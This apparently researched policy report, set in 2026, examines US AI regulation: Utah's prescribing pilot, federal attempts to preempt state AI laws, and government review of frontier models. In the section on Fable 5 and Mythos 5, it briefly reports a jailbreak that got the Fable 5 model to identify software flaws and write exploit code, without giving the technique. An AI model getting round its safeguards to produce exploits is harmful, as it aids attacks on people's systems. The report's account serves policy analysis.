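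A hundred patients is a small sample for deciding to relax supervision. Even with no errors among them, the true error rate could plausibly be 3%. The risk may be acceptable here because the AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and the office excluded children, pregnant patients and severe cases. The same threshold would be reckless for blood thinners, where one mistake can kill. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If a month's prescriptions include five harmful ones that nobody reports, a 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

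Utah can waive only its own rules. A system that prescribes before a professional reviews the decision may fall outside FDA's exemption for clinical software and still need federal clearance.

Doctronic says that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to the Deseret News (2026), but Utah does not appear to have published error or injury rates from any of its prescribing pilots. The office's experience with chatbots better shows what can follow a trial. A few months after the ElizaChat agreement, Utah passed a law that restricts mental health chatbots' use of personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. Legislators had little time to learn from the trial, but they responded to an unsuitable rule by writing a new one that any company could follow. Doctronic and its competitors will also need a new rule, because the office can extend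 a waiver only twice and cannot change the rule being waived.

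## Can the federal government clear away state AI laws?

Utah can waive its own rules for an AI company, but federal agencies cannot waive them. The federal government has to preempt a state law to override it, which generally requires an act of Congress. Congress declined to act in 2025, and Trump then told agencies to use their existing powers to press the states. A year later, no court appears to have struck down a state AI law at the government's request.

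### Three forms of preemption

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognise three ways in which it can displace a state law:

- *Express preemption.* Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating air fares.
- *Conflict preemption.* A state law gives way if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.
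- *Field preemption.* Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, as it did with the safety of nuclear plants.

An agency's rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. An executive order that only directs agencies cannot, because it makes no law for the public that a state law could conflict with. Executive Order 14365, Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, only directs agencies. In *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, Farmer (2026) points out that the order rests on the president's authority over federal agencies. Farmer expects case-by-case litigation to follow.

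Deregulation makes it harder for the federal government to preempt state AI laws. Congress has passed no general AI law, so field preemption is unavailable, and each rule a federal agency repeals leaves one fewer that a state law could conflict with.

### The moratorium that failed

In 2020, OMB wrote in memo M-21-06 that agencies might use their powers against inconsistent, burdensome or duplicative state laws that kept a national market from forming. It also told them to consider leaving state laws alone where a uniform standard was not essential. No agency seems to have acted on this passage.

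In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. They chose that bill because the Senate can pass a budget measure by simple majority. But such measures must concern money, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funding. Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, although Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

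On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed it than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law on imitations of performers' voices. When she withdrew her support, the measure could no longer pass, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

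### What Trump ordered instead

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he objects to "50 discordant" state standards and sets out several ways to act against them until Congress passes a national standard.

| Tool | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Department moved to join one suit and supported another, with no known ruling in its favour |
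| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Notice denying listed states some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No state known to have lost money |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July, apparently not final |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Clock apparently not started |
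| Recommendation to Congress for a preemptive law | None | Framework published, no statute passed |

Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI, but only from the recommendation to Congress, so the task force can still challenge any of them.

### Colorado's law, before and after

Colorado's was the only state law that Trump named. The legislature passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. It was the first comprehensive AI statute in any state, and it required developers and the businesses using their systems to manage risks, assess impacts and notify people. Trump's order states that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes. That could happen if a company made its predictions less accurate to close a gap between groups, but a company can sometimes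 narrow a gap without losing accuracy, as in the earlier hiring example.

The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments and relies on notice and explanation.

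An employer that uses software to rank job applicants must give notice beforehand. If the software ranks an applicant too low for an interview, the employer must explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days of the rejection. The applicant can have wrong personal data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the result who does not simply defer to the software. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

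Colorado had its own reasons to replace the law. Polis had asked for a simpler one on the day he signed the original, and industry had lobbied for one ever since. The legislature acted soon after the Trump administration went to court, so federal pressure may have hurried the change.

Companies still object to details of Colorado's AI rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at a hearing on 26 October 2026, business groups pressed the state for more time to comply. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Colorado's attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that would not bind later decisions.

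### California's laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has regulated the developers of the largest AI models since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

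There is no sign that the Justice Department has challenged SB 53. A suit would be awkward, because the order's main complaint is about laws that change a model's output, and SB 53 requires a company only to publish and follow its own safety plan. But Trump also told the Commerce Department to list disclosure laws that might violate the First Amendment, which protects people from some compelled speech. Elon Musk's company xAI made that argument against another California law, on publishing summaries of training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend that law. California enacted another AI law, SB 813, in 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

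### The lawsuits

Trump told the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful for some other reason. The commerce argument has been difficult since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike will usually survive a commerce challenge. The preemption argument requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and few exist.

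The Justice Department's first case relied on equal protection instead of either argument. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. It alleged that Colorado's 2024 law denied people equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's complaint does not mention effects on other states. The case therefore tests the government's view of disparate impact more than its claim that state laws divide the national market.

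Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court ordered the state not to act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers the replacement law. Mills reports that the suspension was still in place in October. EPIC thinks the replacement may make some or all of the claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions that xAI attacked.

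A judge has sided with Minnesota in a challenge to its law banning technology that generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI. On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), so the decision does not settle whether the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed on the day of the ruling.

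The department's choice of this case is odd. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026), and a ban on fake nude images fits that description.

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to trigger several other tools. It was more than six weeks overdue when the Justice Department went to court in April, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. There has been no sign of it since. Publishing the list needs little legal authority because it changes nobody's duties. Its weakness is political, since a list compiled honestly would probably include laws that Republican states have passed.

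The threat to withhold broadband money has no targets without a list of state laws. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme in 2021 with about $42 billion, and roughly half was left once states had planned their networks. Trump told Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for that remainder "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal law may not allow much. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but courts require it to state them clearly and relate them to the programme's purpose, and the 2021 statute contains no condition about AI laws. Trump seems to have anticipated the second requirement, because he told Commerce to explain how differing AI laws endanger broadband, but Commerce cannot add a condition that Congress left out of the statute by explaining why it would be relevant.

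He also asked every agency to consider whether it could limit its discretionary grants to states that promise not to enforce such laws while receiving the money. This may be the stronger threat, since some grant statutes give agencies wide discretion and a state might back down without going to court. As of June 2026, the White House had not indicated that it would withhold any money, according to ABC News.

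### The two commissions

Trump asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission's powers come mainly from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers communication by wire and radio, and AI models are not telephone companies or broadcasters. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a similar attempt by the FCC to preempt all state laws on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, because the commission had just said it lacked authority to regulate the matter. The FCC appears to have opened no proceeding on AI disclosure, and its deadline starts to run only when Commerce publishes its list.

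In July 2026, nearly four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards ideological ends, and that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, preempts a state law to the extent that the law conflicts with it. Its main example is Colorado, where a developer that could be liable for its customers' discrimination might quietly adjust its model's output. In the FTC's view, the state law would be no defence against a deception claim.

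The theory has a gap, because a company that tells its customers about the adjustment deceives nobody and can obey both laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about state requirements for transparency, risk management and safeguards against discrimination. The firm adds that the FTC could turn to the other kind of conflict and argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to federal purposes because it pressures developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument was more plausible against the 2024 law than against its replacement, under which courts divide liability by relative fault and a developer is generally not liable when a customer uses its system in a way the developer did not intend.

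EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that it would end up deciding which answers are accurate enough. The FTC's position on preemption is weak in any case, because the statement would only be guidance. A state would lose only if a judge independently agreed that Section 5 conflicts with its law.

### How much do differing laws cost?

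Companies that operate nationally have good reason to complain about having to track every state's definitions and deadlines, which is hardest for small companies. However, there are few good figures on this burden. Trump asserted it in his order but didn't estimate it. Crenshaw fairly criticizes Colorado for publishing no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost business, but this also means that nobody can cite such an analysis in favor of preemption.

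The best-known cost estimate is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws would add more than $1 trillion in costs over ten years. Only a minority of states had such a law at the time, and even fewer have a broad AI law now. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of the protections.

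How much a company would save if one federal law replaced state AI laws depends largely on how much the state laws overlap. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company spends $200,000 to comply with one state's AI law, and nine other states then pass their own. If the nine laws closely copy the first and each adds $20,000, the total is $380,000. If each requires a separate system that costs another $200,000, the total is $2 million. A federal law that replaced all ten and cost $250,000 to obey would save the company $130,000 in the first case and $1.75 million in the second.

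Laws on the largest models look closer to the first case. According to ABC News, an Illinois bill built on the California and New York laws and added an independent audit. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. Start-ups, a special concern of Trump's order, fall below SB 53's revenue threshold for the main duties. Laws in other fields have less in common. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills. Work done to comply with other states' laws would help little with that requirement.

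### The states' case

Opposition to preemption comes from both parties. In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the moratorium. They argued that states have a duty to protect their residents and should not lose the power to do so while Congress puts nothing in its place. Republican attorneys general also joined the opposition.

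States can also act sooner than Congress. They have restricted chatbots for children and banned fake nude images while Congress debated. They can also correct a mistake, as Colorado did before its law had affected anyone, and other states can copy what works. The argument for state laws is weaker for the training of large models. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so a rule in one big state can in effect govern the other 49, whose voters had no say.

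Trump's order did not visibly deter state legislators. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some by Republicans, and Illinois passed its bill almost unanimously. Preempting state AI laws would not necessarily stop the attorneys general either. The eight states' suits against OpenAI rest on general consumer law, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*, so a federal law that preempted only AI-specific statutes would not block them.

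### The federal bills of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Trump's advisers published a legislative framework urging Congress to preempt state AI laws and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the main proposals to override state law would impose federal duties in exchange.

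| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Duties on catastrophic risk and regular audits for large developers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |
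| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws, in wording the company will revise | Outside evaluation, and blocking only through a court |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on 4 June. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would clearly cover SB 53 but probably spare most of Colorado's new law, which concerns how businesses use AI. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the draft's reach, though the boundary between development and use would be open to legal dispute. The 269-page draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers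 propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would write existing federal programmes into law.

Labour unions, consumer advocates and leading House Democrats objected to the draft within days. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The proposed three-year preemption is short enough to force Congress to return to the subject, but if Congress then did nothing, companies would face the state laws again.

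The Senate negotiators' draft would go further in both regulating AI companies and limiting state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a "duty of care") and let the government stop the release of an unsafe model. In return, it would override state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated its own bill confidentially until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its language on state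 law was "not precise enough". That wording matters because, if the federal duty is hard to enforce, a broad clause would remove working state laws and leave people with less protection than before.

None of these proposals has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to outlast the November elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. A preemption bill will need Democratic support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats who objected in June wanted stronger protections than those offered with a three-year pause.

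## Why did the government begin to review frontier models in 2026?

Congress has given no agency a general power to approve or block AI models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own models at the government's request. Trump had signed an order that month stating that it did not create a licensing requirement.

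### Mythos and the postponed order

The government changed course because new models could threaten computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but it can also help attackers break in. By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

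Trump still defended deregulation in the June order. He credited the industry's growth to his removal of "bureaucratic constraints", then said that advanced AI raised new national security considerations. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Wanting fewer rules for hospital software is consistent with worrying that foreign hackers will use AI against hospitals.

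Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST examine their major models before and after release. But those agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public results.

Trump was due to sign the new order on 21 May but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. Trump settled on 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.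 Their procedures are, but cutting the access period by two-thirds matters to a company racing its competitors.

### The order of 2 June

Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns repairing government computer systems and sharing information about software flaws. The part on frontier models, in the text published by the White House, works as follows:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for concern.
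2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

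The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might wait much longer, because Trump set no time limit on the partner stage.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, decides which models are covered. Publishing the test questions would show attackers which skills worry the government and let developers train models to pass, but keeping them secret means that a developer near the threshold has to ask whether its model is covered.

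Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The provision is weaker than a ban on licensing because it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Trump also gave up little power by including it. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the order cites no statute that could support a mandatory scheme, so courts would have blocked one.

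### Comparison with the duty Trump revoked

Biden's reporting requirement, which Trump revoked in January 2025, was mandatory but asked for less access.

| | Reporting duty, 2023–2025 | Framework ordered in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer decline? | No | Yes |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No statute cited |
| Models covered | Those above a published amount of computing | Those above a classified level of cyber capability |
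| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, test results and security | Access to the model |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main agency | Commerce Department | NSA determines coverage |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The new threshold is better targeted, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model can be better at hacking than a large one. But the old threshold was easier to apply, since a company could count its own computing operations, and it also covered biological dangers. A 2026 model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside Trump's category.

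Government testers with access to a model can look for dangers that its developer missed or left out of a report. But the Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

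Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

After the government learned of the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the order, received at 5:21 p.m., did not give specific details of the concern. It argued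 that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. The model could well be dangerous without its safeguards even if this jailbreak exposed only routine skills.

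The legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown identifies three difficulties:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
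- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. Most people use Fable remotely.
- The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority. A bill in Congress would let the Commerce Department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubt it already can.

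On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests.

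### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." There is no public sign of a legal order behind the request.

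The two cases came before the procedure existed. Trump had given agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and they reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 9 September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare.

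### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised four layers of protection: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the promises include protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

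The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force agreed on several. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

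The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but cannot report whether its controls are adequate until those standards are set. The companies also choose the auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the law sets its standards and penalties.

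### Which steps are binding?

Only the export controls are known to have legally restricted a developer's release of a model.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind developers? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No, only agencies | The president's power over the executive branch |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until lifted on 30 June | Export control law, contested in court |
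| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No known legal duty | Government request |
| 30 June | Anthropic's commitments | Indirectly, since Commerce can reimpose controls | Export control law |
| August | Framework for early access | Officially no | Executive Order 14409 |
| 29 September | Safety accord | No | The companies' agreement |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | No | The companies' agreement |

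Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The FTC could still pursue a company for deception if it told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had.

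### Is this a licensing system?

Officials insist that they have not created a licensing system or an "FDA for AI". The FDA must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, but no published rule requires approval for an AI model. When Trump signed the June order, the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

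Among critics, Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who may read it. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, reached a similar conclusion much earlier in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argues that the voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary system of prior approval and that events in June proved it.

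These critics have different objections. Ball fears that the government will hold up useful models. EFF also objects to opaque discretion, as does the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which warns that AI companies will always have to watch for "creative" enforcement. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute that makes the process transparent, fair and technically grounded. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, says the administration dismissed the risks and so hired too few experts, leaving an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve.

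Some suspect a political motive. In February Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June directive selective treatment of a disfavoured firm. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation, though OpenAI faced a much milder restriction.

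Lutnick required a licence, so "licensing" accurately describes what happened to Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, but calling it a "system" is harder to support. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June without needing permission, and two interventions in one month do not establish that every developer must wait for approval. The August framework might settle the question, but nobody outside the process can read it. The government claims less power over models than FDA has over drugs, but a drug company gets published criteria, a target date for a decision and a way to appeal.

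### Does the lack of a statute increase discretion?

Several critics argue that the government's refusal to regulate AI has made its control over the technology more arbitrary. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent private letters telling a chip maker that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer, and has often followed them with public rules. If the government is unwilling to consider broader safety rules for AI, it may have to rely on private letters alone.

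OpenAI accepted Commerce's request two weeks after the agency had shown what it could do to a competitor, though no known law obliged OpenAI to accept. The timing suggests that Commerce's power made the request hard to refuse, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to accept, such as wanting to influence the permanent procedure.

The lack of a statute alone does not explain the reviews. Lutnick did use a statute, the 2018 act, which Congress wrote broadly. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including public comment and ordinary judicial review. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's more precise argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The United States also had no general AI law in 2025, when the government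 left new models largely alone. Officials began to intervene once the models alarmed them and they found an old power that seemed to fit.

The administration could also have limited its own discretion without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control covering every model that has them. Officials could publish the framework's deadlines, the reasons they may ask for a delay, and how to appeal, while keeping the test questions secret.

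A new statute might not reduce officials' discretion either. If Congress let an agency block any model it considered "unsafe" and did not define the word, developers would be little better off. To limit discretion, the law would have to set criteria and time limits, let companies appeal, and stop officials from using export controls to avoid those limits. The court test in Anthropic's draft bill would have made the June withdrawal much harder, even if the government had been right about the danger and had only hours to act.

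## Does regulation slow AI down?

Economists have good evidence that some costly rules reduce innovation, meaning the creation of new products. Most of it comes from studies of labour law, privacy law and medical device regulation, and very little from studies of AI rules. The evidence that regulation reduces adoption, meaning businesses' use of existing AI products, is weaker and comes mainly from surveys. Removing a rule may not reverse its effect, and nobody appears to have tested whether the federal changes made since 2025 have done so.

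A rule can affect innovation and adoption differently. The cost of FDA approval may stop a start-up from developing a diagnostic program, while hospitals remain free to write letters with a chatbot. A bank's duty to explain loan refusals may keep it from using an existing model.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm takes on many extra duties when it reaches 50 employees. For example, it must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and set up a health and safety committee. A firm just below the threshold therefore has less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

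Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen tested this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, using data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology think tank. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. When demand grew in their export markets, firms usually patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because all the firms operated in the same economy.

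They used a model to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the drop below the threshold is visible in the data. The rules reduced only incremental patents, not radical ones, and shifted innovation towards labour-saving automation. Such labour rules might therefore increase demand for some AI.

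Aghion and his co-authors cite other studies of labour law that reached different results. Acharya and colleagues found that stronger job protection increased innovation. Griffith and Macartney found that it reduced radical but not incremental innovation, the reverse of the French result. Some AI laws, such as California's SB 53, have a size threshold like the French one, but probably too few companies are near it for anyone to repeat the French study.

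### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It is closer to AI regulation because it limits how companies use personal data, including to train models.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in European technology companies with investment in the United States and elsewhere, using deals from 2014 to 2019. After the regulation took effect, European companies received fewer and smaller investments relative to companies in the other places. This relative decline was largest for new companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers.

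MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* cites an early version of the study, which found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal. The economists estimated that total weekly funding in each country and technology category fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. That is much less than the fall of about half that combining the first two figures would suggest.

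Comparing European investment with American investment can overstate how much Europe lost because of the GDPR. If an investor moves $1 million from a Berlin company to one in Boston, the gap between the two regions grows by $2 million, although Europe has lost only $1 million. Anything else that raised American investment in 2018, such as that year's corporate tax cut, could also look like an effect of the GDPR.

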